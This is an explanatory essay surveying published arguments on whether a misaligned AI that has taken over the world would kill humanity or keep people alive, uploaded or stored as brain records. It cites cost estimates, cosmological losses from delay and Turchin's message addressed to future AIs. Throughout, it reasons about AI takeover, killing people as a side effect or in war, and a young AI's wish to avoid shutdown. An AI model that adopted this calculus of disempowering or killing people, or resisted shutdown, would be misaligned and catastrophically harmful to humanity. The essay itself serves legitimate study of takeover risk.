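# Why an indifferent misaligned AI might preserve or simulate human minds

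## What keeping human minds means, and why indifference alone would not do it

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often consider an AI that takes control of the world while pursuing goals its makers did not intend. They call such an AI *misaligned*, and many expect it to kill everyone, even if it does not hate people. Its mines, factories and computers would use up the land, air and sunlight people depend on, and nobody could stop it. A smaller body of writing, mostly essays and their comment threads, considers whether such an AI might instead keep people alive, or keep something of them: stored brain scans, copies running on computers, or human-like minds in a simulated world.

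The case assumes that humans have completely lost control. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power that Earth's civilisation has. It excludes cases in which the AIs buy that power from humans and then largely honour the deal, and cases in which digital successors of humanity hold an appreciable share of it. In this situation, the AI could take anything people own.

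Writers usually refer to a single AI, but the basic argument changes little if there are several. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discuss coalitions of AIs in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a coalition that had agreed to divide the available resources would be as unwilling as a single AI to let newcomers claim a share.

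### Instrumental reasons and terminal preferences

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, call a goal *terminal* if an agent cares about it for its own sake, as people care about fun or good food, and *instrumental* if the agent pursues it because it helps with something else. Hardly anyone manufactures plastic for its own sake; people make it because it is useful. In a well-functioning mind, an instrumental goal lasts only as long as it is useful. A robot on its way to fetch coffee has a reason to dodge a truck, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is destroyed. If being destroyed somehow got the coffee delivered, the robot would have a reason to let the truck hit it.

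An *indifferent* AI gives human survival and welfare no weight for their own sake. A *nearly indifferent* AI gives them a very small weight. The two sound alike, and the difference between them decides a great deal, as a simple inequality makes clear. Let *b* be what the AI's other goals gain from having people around; *b* is negative if people are mainly a danger. Let *c* be what the AI gives up by keeping them, including the best other use it could make of the same matter, energy and time. Let *w* be the value it places on their survival for its own sake, in the same units. The AI keeps people if

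*b* + *w* > *c*.

Under strict indifference, *w* is zero, so the AI has reason to keep people only if *b* exceeds *c*. Because *c* includes the best other use of the resources, people have to be more useful than anything else the AI could make from what they consume. If *w* is even slightly above zero, people may survive without being useful, provided that *c* is small enough. It may be very small compared with the *reachable universe*, the matter and energy that an expanding civilisation from Earth could ever get to.

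### The default argument for elimination

The best-known short statement of the case against survival is Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He wrote it partly in response to an essay about trade between the strong and the weak, and he doesn't claim the ideas are original, only that he was collecting points he had found himself repeating aloud. Soares asks whether an AI that does not care about people might still let them live because it has no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. He begins his answer with Yudkowsky's line that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

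Living things store energy, so an AI could burn the whole biosphere as fuel. Soares recalls that a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight collected over a day, though he warns that he has not checked the figure for years. The extra energy would speed up whatever the AI was doing, including launching its probes. Probes that leave earlier can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving galaxies permanently out of reach. Soares argues that the biosphere would be worth harvesting if it yielded more energy than it took to collect, even though Earth holds very little energy compared with the Sun, because the AI can harvest both.

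One commenter on the post objected that even a powerful AI has limited machines and attention, so burning the life of Antarctica might never be worth the effort. Another answered that an AI short of machines would build more. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that the energy in the biosphere is a rounding error. He is probably right that it is small, since the AI can burn it only once. But even a small gain is enough reason to burn the biosphere if the AI has no reason to preserve it.

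The AI could also kill everything in the biosphere without touching it, by enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's output) or by taking the Sun apart. Soares notes that the Earth would freeze in either case. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) explains why an AI might want the Sun. It is eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the physical limits on how much a computer can calculate and remember rise with its mass and energy.

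An AI that built a shell around the Sun could leave a gap for Earth, which catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), replies that a request isn't persuasive just because it is small. He points out that Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, will not send a stranger $77.18, which is about the same proportion. The comparison works well for a strictly indifferent AI but less well for a nearly indifferent one, because people and governments do spend small shares of their wealth on things they barely care about, as Christiano pointed out in his comment on Soares's post.

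The argument does not depend on a Dyson sphere, which several commenters doubted anyone could build soon, or at all. Christiano thought a more important and more plausible danger was that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate. Greenblatt likewise expects industrial expansion to kill people by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans.

Soares adds a reason unrelated to fuel. People who have just built one superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, can build another, which might be strong enough to cause the first one trouble. To watch people forever, the AI would need a monitoring system that could withstand clever attempts to subvert it, and Soares thinks taking people apart would be much easier. In *Instrumental Convergence*, he and Yudkowsky argue that the threat is urgent because a rival could destroy the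 first AI or force it to share the universe, and the first AI does not control how soon the rival arrives.

Readers attacked this step most, and on the whole their arguments were stronger. One commenter estimated that an AI could post several superintelligent guards beside every human using few resources compared with what it takes to feed the human. Another suggested destroying technology and sparing people, since eight billion people without computers would not produce a rival any time soon. Many of them would still die, because they depend on a global supply chain. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write of removing humanity's *ability* to create competing AIs, which need not mean removing humanity. The danger from rivals seems most serious early on and fades as the AI secures its hold on the world. Guarding humans would still take modest resources, and an indifferent AI would get nothing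 in return.

### Trade, horses and cows

Perhaps people could give the AI something in return. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, the essay to which Soares was partly replying, disputes that the powerful have no use for trade with the weak. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, but we can't trade with them because nobody can explain the job to an ant. Humans and an AI would be able to communicate.

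Grace's point refutes the ant comparison, but Soares relies on a different one. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take its trading partner apart once it could rearrange the atoms into a better one. A machine that did the work without payment would be better still. Ordinary trade depends on each side keeping its own body and land, whatever use the other could make of them, and nobody guarantees that after a takeover. People would then have to be worth more to the AI than the most valuable thing it could build in their place, which is the condition that *c* imposes in the inequality above.

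People in this debate often point out that humans have not killed all the cows or horses, despite having complete power over them. Soares answers that humans keep cows for an instrumental reason, because they do not yet know how to turn the same ingredients into something they would rather have. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without the animal, and if they succeed the number of cows may collapse, just as the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile. Soares accepts that plenty of horses are still alive, and says this is because some humans like horses. This terminal preference continued to protect horses after cars made them less useful.

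Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* by imagining an AI that cares about symmetry. The AI could use the atoms of a human body to make something far more symmetrical, so it would not treasure humanity for having symmetrical bodies or for making car wheels. Even if it had an odd notion of symmetry that ranked humans highest, it would have no reason to keep the humans now living. It would do better to clone the most symmetrical one and store the clones using as few resources as possible. Egg producers have treated chickens in much this way. They bred birds that lay faster and housed them in whatever conditions gave the cheapest eggs, and the pressure to treat the birds better has come from people who care about chickens.

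*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* applies the same reasoning to advice. A team of a human and a chess program now plays worse than the program alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of viewpoints, it could design AI minds that differ from one another far more than humans do and use less energy.

The goods in these examples (heat, eggs, symmetry and advice) can all come from many sources, and humans are seldom the best one. The reasoning is much weaker when the AI wants something that only the actual people of Earth can supply, such as facts about how they think, or a reward from someone who cares what happened to them. Any case for an indifferent AI keeping human minds has to rest on a motive of this kind.

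### What the argument assumes

Soares says at the top of his post that he is explaining why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity (and sentient life more generally)" would destroy it. He made the opening more precise after arguing with critics in the comments, where he acknowledged more than once that the post alone does not show that everyone will die. That conclusion also requires the claim that the AI will not care about people at all. He believes this because he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully, but he did not defend the claim there. He used the same conditional wording on the podcast Clearer Thinking shortly before the book came out in September 2025, saying that if AIs "don't care about you at all", people tend to die as a side effect.

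People who disagree with Soares about the likely outcome mostly agree that indifference alone would not keep humans alive. Greenblatt considers literal human extinction unlikely, yet he writes that all humans would die if the AIs had effectively all power, did not care about humans, and had no outside incentive to keep anyone alive. Christiano disputed the premise that AIs would be completely indifferent. He thought complete indifference was possible but less likely than other routes to mass death, such as a war between AI systems in which each had to grab resources quickly.

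An AI can be wholly indifferent to people and still find them valuable for trade or science, or be unsure how other powerful beings would react to humanity's destruction. Greenblatt alludes to this possibility in mentioning outside incentives, and one of Soares's commenters also noticed it. Soares agreed it was plausible that an AI would save human brain states and sell them to aliens, and he declined to argue with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer. He had left such cases out because people who ask why the AI would kill them are usually wondering why it would not leave them alone. He also thought that every plausible way for humanity to continue involves something he would call death.

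### Five outcomes that discussions run together

Two people can agree that an AI "might keep us" and mean very different things. One may be thinking of brain scans stored for later sale, and the other of a surviving population that lives much as before but under surveillance. The phrase covers at least five outcomes that need separate names.

| Outcome | What exists | Is anyone alive? | Does anyone have experiences? | Must the AI keep spending resources? |
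|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living humans | Biological people, on Earth or in a shelter | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a habitat, food and guards |
| Emulations | Running computer copies of particular people | The copies are, if a running mind counts as alive; the original bodies may be dead | Yes, if computation can produce experience | Yes, on computing, for as long as they run |
| Records | Stored data sufficient to reconstruct a person's mind | No | No | Hardly any, beyond safe storage |
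| Simulated humans | New human-like minds inside a computed world | Nobody from before the takeover, unless the AI copies them | Yes, on the same condition as emulations | Only while the simulation runs |
| Facsimiles | Human-like beings that the AI has altered to its own taste | Yes, though arguably none of the people it started from | Probably, unless the AI removes the capacity | Yes, as for living humans or emulations |

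The first row covers two quite different fates. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very small motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, and house the survivors in a shelter. The AI would give up more resources by sparing the Earth than by running a shelter, and more by running a shelter than by running emulations, which many writers call *uploads*.

People disagree about whether a copy of a mind is the same person as the original. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection. A stored record of a mind has no experiences, but it can be run as an emulation at any time, so whether the person has died may depend on what happens centuries later. One commenter on Soares's post would not count people as killed if the AI froze their brains and eventually revived them.

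An emulation continues, or at least copies, a particular person, whereas a simulated human may correspond to nobody who ever lived. The two are easy to confuse because both run on computers and both might feel pain. Greenblatt therefore does not count simulated humans who are not derived from living people when judging whether humanity has gone extinct. Trillions of such minds could exist after everyone now alive had died.

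The idea of a facsimile comes from Soares's exchange with Christiano. Soares suggested that if humans decided to preserve the natural environment and had unlimited technology, they might well change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that liked having humans around might change them in similar ways, and he would not call the result survival. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky imagine an AI preserving a humanity that it has edited to be more palatable, much as conservationists might edit the parasites out of nature. One commenter was unconvinced by the analogy and said he would keep some true wilderness if he controlled a fraction of the reachable universe. Whether the changed humans have survived is a matter of degree. For Greenblatt, it depends on consent and the size of the change, and he would count an AI that rewired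 everyone's brain to approve of it as having killed them.

An AI whose only reasons are instrumental would pick whichever outcome served its purpose with the fewest resources, whether or not people preferred it. If it wanted the information in a brain, a record would be enough, and a commenter on Soares's post expected that the best way to get one would be a scan that destroys the brain. If it wanted to know how humans behave, it might simulate them and end the simulation once it had the answer. It would keep people alive only if its purpose required living people, for example because a buyer insisted on them.

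## How little it would cost to keep humans

The less an AI gives up by keeping people, the weaker its reason for keeping them can be. If *c*, the cost in the earlier inequality, is close to zero, even an unlikely benefit could outweigh it. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will later give it a ten-thousandth of the resources of the reachable universe for having kept people alive. Its expected gain is one part in ten billion of those resources, so keeping people is worthwhile if it uses less than that.

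Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, which he thought was far less than people would spend on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He also pointed out that with so few resources at stake, a faint wish to be rid of people would decide the outcome as easily as a faint wish to keep them.

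Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research give similar estimates. He expects that keeping people physically alive would slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Sparing the Earth from catastrophic damage would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth or less. Both men were guessing, and Greenblatt warned that his notes were low-effort. The length of the delay is hard to check because it depends on how an industrial explosion would unfold, but cosmologists know enough to calculate how many resources the AI would lose from a given delay.

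### Why delay costs more than land

An AI would have to expand its industry more slowly, or move it into space sooner, to keep Earth livable. The AI's first long-range probes would then leave later and reach fewer galaxies.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast the number falls. Anything that leaves Earth today at the speed of light can eventually reach places now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting shortens that radius by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about

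3 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. The region holds about 20 billion galaxies, and roughly three of them slip away each year. This is an average, since galaxies bound together by gravity leave as a group.

An AI that delayed by one month would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. It would have to wait about five years to lose a billionth. Christiano's range corresponds to delays from two days to five years. Greenblatt's ceiling of a billionth looks high if he is right that the delay would be less than a month.

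Ord finds that these fractional losses are nearly the same for probes travelling at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, although a civilisation limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. His figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it doesn't, the losses from waiting would need to be recalculated.

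Land and sunlight are trivial by comparison. Ord estimates the power of the sunlight reaching Earth, of the whole Sun, and of all the stars in the region we could affect. The last two rows of this table are the first two figures divided by the third.

| What the AI gives up | Share of everything within reach |
|---|---|
| One year's head start | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One month's head start | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
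| All the Sun's light | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |

In the long run, a patient AI would lose less than a billionth as much by giving up the Sun as by being delayed a month. The Sun and the Earth matter to it mainly because it has to start there. If it could start without them, it could leave both alone with little loss.

Supporting the people themselves takes little energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would keep everyone alive. That is about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People use energy for much more than staying alive, but Ord puts all the power humanity now controls at 12 trillion watts, which is less than a ten-thousandth of that sunlight.

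### What a record of everyone would weigh

A record uses even fewer resources, because it needs no food, air or living space. Keeping it mainly takes storage material, and the amount depends on how many bytes describe a mind and how tightly the AI can pack them.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the structured information in a map of a human brain's connections at a few petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). Ten petabytes, or 10¹⁶ bytes, leaves some margin. For density, Columbia University's *New Coding Strategy Maximizes Data-Storage Capacity of DNA Molecules* describes researchers who wrote files, including a film from 1895, into synthetic DNA and read them back without errors. Their method packs 215 petabytes into a gram. For 8.2 billion people the sum is

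(8.2 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁶) ÷ (2.15 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁸ grams.

Records of the minds of everyone alive today would weigh about 380 tonnes, roughly as much as a fully loaded jumbo jet, or less than a twentieth of a gram per person.

The number of bytes is much less certain than the density. Discover's *Pushing the Theoretical Limits of DNA Data Storage* gives 2.5 petabytes for the brain's memory capacity, which would cut the total to about 95 tonnes. But the brain's memory capacity is not the same as the amount of data needed to describe it fully. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats which biological details a faithful emulation needs as a central, unresolved question. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or the copy might also need individual molecules and their shapes, hormones, and the brain's many cells that are not neurons. Most of today's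 wiring maps contain little molecular information. The report also leaves aside whether an emulation would be conscious or keep someone's personality, so ten petabytes could be far too low for a record that preserves a person.

An AI that didn't know which details mattered could keep the raw images instead. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 10²¹ bytes, 100,000 times the figure used above. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a Wellcome Trust report estimating that the images for a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would take up about 500 petabytes. Scaling that up to the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives a similar figure, 6 × 10²⁰ bytes.

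At 10²¹ bytes each, the records of everyone alive would weigh about 38 million tonnes. That is nearly 5 kilograms per person, more than three times the weight of a brain, so the AI would save material by keeping the brains themselves. Researchers already fix brains chemically before slicing and imaging them, and everyone's brains together weigh about 11 million tonnes, a minute fraction of the Earth's mass. Storage would therefore take little material even if describing a brain required an enormous number of bytes, provided that the fixing preserved whatever details mattered.

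Making the records would take more effort than storing them. Imaging one human brain with a single current microscope would take about 16,000 years, according to an estimate in the same essay on emulation and AI. An AI could do the work faster, or preserve the brains and scan them later, when it had machines to spare. Collecting what people had written would be much easier, but it could not replace scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it.

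### Low cost is not a motive

None of these figures is a reason for an AI to keep anyone. In his 2024 essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky disputes the argument that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. An AI that left a gap for Earth in a Dyson sphere would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light and get nothing in return unless it wanted something on Earth that needs light.

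Whether Bernard Arnault sends a stranger $77 likewise depends on whether he wants to. Random generosity would not help, because he would run out of money before making three billion gifts of $77, and there are far more than three billion things he might spend it on. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want to keep people, nobody would need to argue from the size of the solar system, since a small part of the sunlight reaching Earth would be enough.

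Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy their sunlight from an AI. He thinks it would be odd if people could produce more from that sunlight than the AI could, by the AI's own standards. Some optimists cite the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which explains why two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, the hours fall to 25 and 45. The example assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land, but people would have no such guarantee after an AI takeover.

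Readers objected that Arnault was a poor example of a miser. One put his charitable giving at about $100 million, or roughly 0.1% of his wealth, a far larger share than Earth receives of the sunlight. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that nothing makes humanity special to an AI. One of them imagined a much later AI asking why humans deserved an Earth more than all the generations of AI in between. By the figures above, a patient AI could satisfy thousands of such claims with a tiny share of its resources, but it would still need a reason to satisfy any of them.

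Yudkowsky is right that size alone would not protect people. But Christiano starts from the possibility that an AI cares slightly about people, and argues that this might be enough because keeping them would take so few resources. Several readers complained that Yudkowsky's essay did not address this argument. The resource estimates have no bearing on whether training would leave an AI with even slight concern for people.

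One commenter agreed that an AI might care a little about humans but doubted that it would care enough. He supposed that the AI would pay one dollar for a person's survival, which would not buy air, food and shelter in an economy that was rapidly taking the Earth apart, because these would be complicated manufactured goods. The figures suggest that these goods would still cost very little for a patient AI in full control, though some AIs would be neither patient nor in full control.

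### When keeping people would be expensive

Ord's figure for the loss from delay assumes an AI that values a galaxy as much in ten billion years as it would today. An AI that cared more about the near future would lose much more by waiting. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about one part in 1,200 of all it hoped to gain from a month's delay, 50 million times Ord's figure. Greenblatt thinks very small motives may stop being enough to keep humans once the loss from a month's delay is much more than one part in a million. The loss would reach one part in a million if the AI discounted the future by just over a thousandth of one per cent a year.

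Land would also matter more to an impatient AI. Galaxies that take millions of years to reach would be worth almost nothing to it, and most of the resources it cared about would be in the Sun and its planets. Earth is the largest rocky body in the solar system, so the AI would have a use for it. Christiano mentions a related case, in which the AI specifically wants to turn the Earth into a giant data centre.

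However, impatient AIs may be less likely to end up in charge. Greenblatt points out that they would gain less from a takeover, especially if it took so long that much of the value was lost by the end. They would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

Competition could make even a patient AI lose more by protecting people. Suppose that two equally powerful AIs are racing to expand, that each doubles its industry every month, and that one pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival is then twice its size. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their strength, the one that paused gets a third instead of a half. It loses a sixth of everything, although the pause reduces the total available to the two of them by only one part in 60 billion. Both could avoid this by agreeing to slow down, if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

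Christiano thought conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares told him he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead and end them quickly. Soares is more pessimistic about AI than Christiano in most respects, but his view here implies that an AI would sacrifice less by keeping people alive. Christiano remarked that on views like Soares's, which he finds implausible, protecting people would delay the AI by hours or days rather than months.

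An AI that is not yet secure would have the best reason to think it could lose a lot by sparing people. If it saw even a one-in-a-million chance that surviving humans would build a rival that took everything from it, the expected loss would be 60,000 times the loss from a month's delay. Christiano acknowledged that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win. But it might also provoke resistance that the AI couldn't defeat, and Greenblatt notes that an AI might spare people for a while to keep human allies.

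The reply is that an AI that had already won would also need few resources to guard people. The commenter on Soares's post who proposed several superintelligent guards for each person added that the guards could also run the habitat and would be copies of machines the AI already used everywhere else. If the guards used as much power as the bodies they guarded, people and guards together would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that the machinery for keeping humanity safe and harmless would take only a fraction of whatever the AI had set aside for people, but concedes that the AI would have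 to care enough to set anything aside. The argument that guarding takes few resources is weaker for the early months, when the AI may have few guards to spare and many other uses for them.

An AI could also fail to preserve humans through simple neglect, even if preserving them took few resources. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, because remembering and arranging them takes more effort than they seem to be worth. Greenblatt thinks an AI might likewise care slightly about humans, know that it did, and never get around to doing anything. He considers this unlikely, since an AI running a vast industrial expansion would be better placed than any human organisation to attend to small things. He estimates about a one in five chance that a small motive would fail to protect people, whether through neglect, impatience or a race.

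Most of these problems apply much less to records than to living people. A preserved brain cannot build a rival AI, and it doesn't need a livable planet. The AI could also preserve only a few thousand brains, which would take about a millionth of the work of preserving everyone's. An AI that was in a hurry or felt threatened could therefore decide against keeping humans alive and still find it worthwhile to store some of their brains.

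## Existing humans as a source of information

Even if an AI could store human brains with almost no effort, it would still need a reason to do so. The simplest candidate is the information in them, because the AI could use it without finding a buyer or caring about anyone. The premises are that human brains hold information that exists nowhere else, that an AI that destroys them can never get it back, and that the AI does not yet know what it will later want to know. The conclusion is that the AI should keep the people, or at least a record of them, until it is sure it has no use for them.

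*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) defends this argument at length. Turchin addresses the AI itself, assuming that any AI trying to improve itself will read what people have written about AI. He puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1%. Many of its roughly 40 arguments for sparing humanity depend on making the AI suspect that it is living in a simulation, but the arguments about information do not. Turchin writes that each person holds a great deal of unique information, which an AI might preserve with few resources but could almost never reconstruct. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* likewise complained that Soares had left out the value of humans for science, but did not say what the AI would study.

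### Value of information and option value

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn something before it acts. *Option value* is what an agent gains by keeping a choice open until later, when it may know more.

Suppose an AI may have to choose between two designs for a machine. The first is worth 100 units to it if a certain claim about human brains is true, the second is worth 100 if the claim is false, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. The AI gives the claim a 60% chance of being true, so without more information it would pick the first design and expect 60 units. If it could examine some brains first, it would always pick correctly and get 100 units, so the information is worth 40 units to it.

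The AI also thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that it will ever face this choice, so keeping the brains is worth a thousandth of 40 units, or 0.04. If storing them takes 0.01 units, the AI should keep them, although it will almost certainly never look at them. But if it later becomes 99% sure of the fact by some other route, examining the brains would be worth only 1 unit and keeping them only 0.001, so the AI should throw them away.

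An AI could make this calculation without feeling curious. Yudkowsky and Soares explain how in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They imagine someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt for no good reason and finds buried treasure. An AI could notice that investigating oddities sometimes turns up something useful, and make a policy of it. For example, it might always investigate a strange squawking noise, but dig up a discoloured patch of ground only when digging took little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares use this account to show that an AI would not need human emotions. It also lends some support to the case for keeping records, since an AI that had already secured its position would need very few of its resources to store preserved brains.

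Turchin considers the objection that an AI might ignore small chances of large gains on principle, to protect itself from people who invent threats and promises. He replies that some of his arguments, including the one about information, do not depend on small chances. The objection is also weaker here because the AI could work out the value of human brains without anyone promising it anything, even if it distrusted a message written to influence it.

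### What an AI could learn only from humans

No two brains are alike, and an AI could not work out one person's memories from another's. But the arrangement of pebbles on a beach is also unique, and few people would expect an AI to record it. Turchin argues that an AI should preserve all information because nobody knows which of it will prove critical, and he recommends sparing the whole Earth partly for this reason. Following this rule everywhere would leave no matter for anything else, so an AI would have to rank things by how likely they were to be useful. Human brains would probably rank well above pebbles because they are the product of long evolution and a lifetime of learning, but the AI would also have to weigh them against every other source of knowledge.

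Yudkowsky makes a similar point about trade in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He compares buying sunlight from an AI to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault in exchange for an Oreo cookie. Even if the cookie were worth more than $77 to Arnault, he would refuse if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, an AI with a general question about intelligence could study other animals, other AIs or minds it had designed for the purpose. For questions about humans, it would already have their books, films, medical records and DNA sequences. It would need actual brains only for what these sources leave out, such as private memories and the detailed wiring of a brain.

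An AI would not need every brain to learn what people have in common. If one person in a thousand has some feature, a random sample of 10,000 people has a 99.995% chance of including at least one of them. For a feature found in one person in a million, a sample of 10 million, about an eighth of one per cent of humanity, gives the same chance. This argument therefore gives an AI a much better reason to keep the first few million brains than to keep the rest.

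Some people might know things that a random sample would miss. Turchin tells the AI that its makers know the correct version of its goals, which it will never learn if it kills them. He advises it to keep them alive forever and not to alter their minds, in case that damages what they know. This might persuade an AI that wanted to do what its makers meant, but a misaligned AI wants something else, and could understand what they meant without caring. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes, and would refuse any new goal that led to fewer cubes. An AI that was still unsure of its own goals might have more use for its makers, but it could question or scan them and then no longer need them.

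### Losses that cannot be undone

Turchin's second premise is that killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a reason to. He thinks the small chance that people will prove useful and the small chance that they will cause trouble therefore don't cancel out. He advises the AI to put off every irreversible act at least until it has finished improving itself or has built a complete model of the universe. By his reasoning, even a single death is a loss, because it destroys information.

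The asymmetry is weaker than he suggests, because people who remain free might build a rival AI, and the first AI might then have no later chance to act. And irreversibility matters only if the AI cannot replace what it loses. People who clean a kitchen kill bacteria that nobody has studied, but they lose nothing if they could find similar bacteria elsewhere or learn the same facts another way.

Waiting also causes permanent losses. By Ord's figures, an AI that delayed its expansion by a month to protect people would be certain to lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could reach. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance that living people would later tell it something it could not learn otherwise, that information would have to be worth at least a sixty-thousandth of everything within reach to justify the delay. Storing brains causes hardly any delay, so far less valuable information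 could justify it.

Turchin claims that people will always be worth more to the AI than their atoms. He estimates that a space station for all of humanity would need about 10 tonnes of material per person, or roughly 100 billion tonnes in total. This is less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter within easy reach in the inner solar system. He thinks it is safe to put the usefulness of humans at 1% of the value of all the AI's resources. He calculates the amount of material, but the 1% is a guess that covers all his reasons together, including the ones about simulations, and the comparison depends almost entirely on it.

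He also argues that human atoms matter less as the AI grows, because they become a smaller share of what it owns. But an AI that owns a galaxy can make at least as many paperclips from a tonne of rock as an AI that owns one planet, so the smaller share alone doesn't show that the atoms matter less. Information gives a better reason to expect the balance to shift, because a fact that improves every factory is worth more to an AI with more factories. But a larger AI would also have many more ways to discover that fact without human help.

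Turchin adds that working out whether people are useful might take more computation than the AI could gain from their atoms, so it would do better to spare them and decide later. He also points out that the AI would have to model his mind to assess his arguments properly, which would amount to uploading him. But an AI could postpone the decision just as well by storing people's brains.

### Living people or records

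In one passage Turchin nearly concedes this. If the AI must kill humanity, he asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or by scanning them and keeping the data almost forever. Elsewhere he suggests that an AI that wanted the Earth's material for space travel could upload everyone, use the planet, and recreate it later when resources were easier to obtain. He calls this "borrowing human atoms". An AI that wanted only information would not object to this plan, because once it had a complete scan, it could learn nothing more from the living person and would no longer need to provide food, air and guards.

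With a good record, an AI could even recreate living people later. Turchin imagines an AI keeping human DNA and history for billions of years and bringing people back if it found a use for them. If it also had full brain scans, it could run emulations of people who had once lived. It would have a reason to keep people alive in the meantime only if its records might be incomplete.

Living people might well remain useful to an AI that had already scanned them, at least at first, given the doubts Zanichelli and colleagues raise about how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. An AI that scanned people and then destroyed them could discover too late that it had left something out. Experiments on living people could reduce this risk, because a scan shows how a brain is arranged at one moment, whereas in a living brain the AI could change one thing and watch what followed. It could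 teach someone a skill and see which connections changed, or raise children in different surroundings and compare how their brains developed. It could also ask an emulation and the person it was copied from the same questions, and any differences that chance could not explain would show that the scan had missed something.

An AI's best informational reason to keep people alive is to test emulations against them, but this requires only a limited number of people for a limited time. A few thousand might be enough. Once the emulations had passed, they would be better subjects than living people, because the AI could restart one from exactly the same state and change a single detail. The experiments might also be painful, and an AI that wanted only the results would have no reason of its own to reduce the pain.

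A common reply to the case for records is that scanning would take a lot of an AI's resources early on. It might therefore keep people alive until it had machines to spare, and by then it would have so much matter elsewhere that their atoms would hardly be worth collecting. Turchin uses the term *Young AI* for a system that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He argues that such a system has another reason to wait, because people still run the power stations and factories it depends on.

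But a Young AI would also have the most to fear from people. Turchin himself estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for it than going without people's atoms. If it wanted both safety and information, it could preserve people's brains immediately and scan them later. The reply also assumes that atoms are the main thing an AI gains by getting rid of people. If the greater danger to people is fast industrial growth that makes the Earth unlivable, they could die even if the AI didn't want their atoms.

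An AI could also lose the information by acting too quickly. Brain tissue starts to break down soon after death, so an AI that killed most people in a war or with a disease would lose most of what their brains contained unless it had prepared to collect them. If it valued the information, but not enough to delay its attack, it might end up with only the brains of a few survivors.

### When an AI would have learned enough

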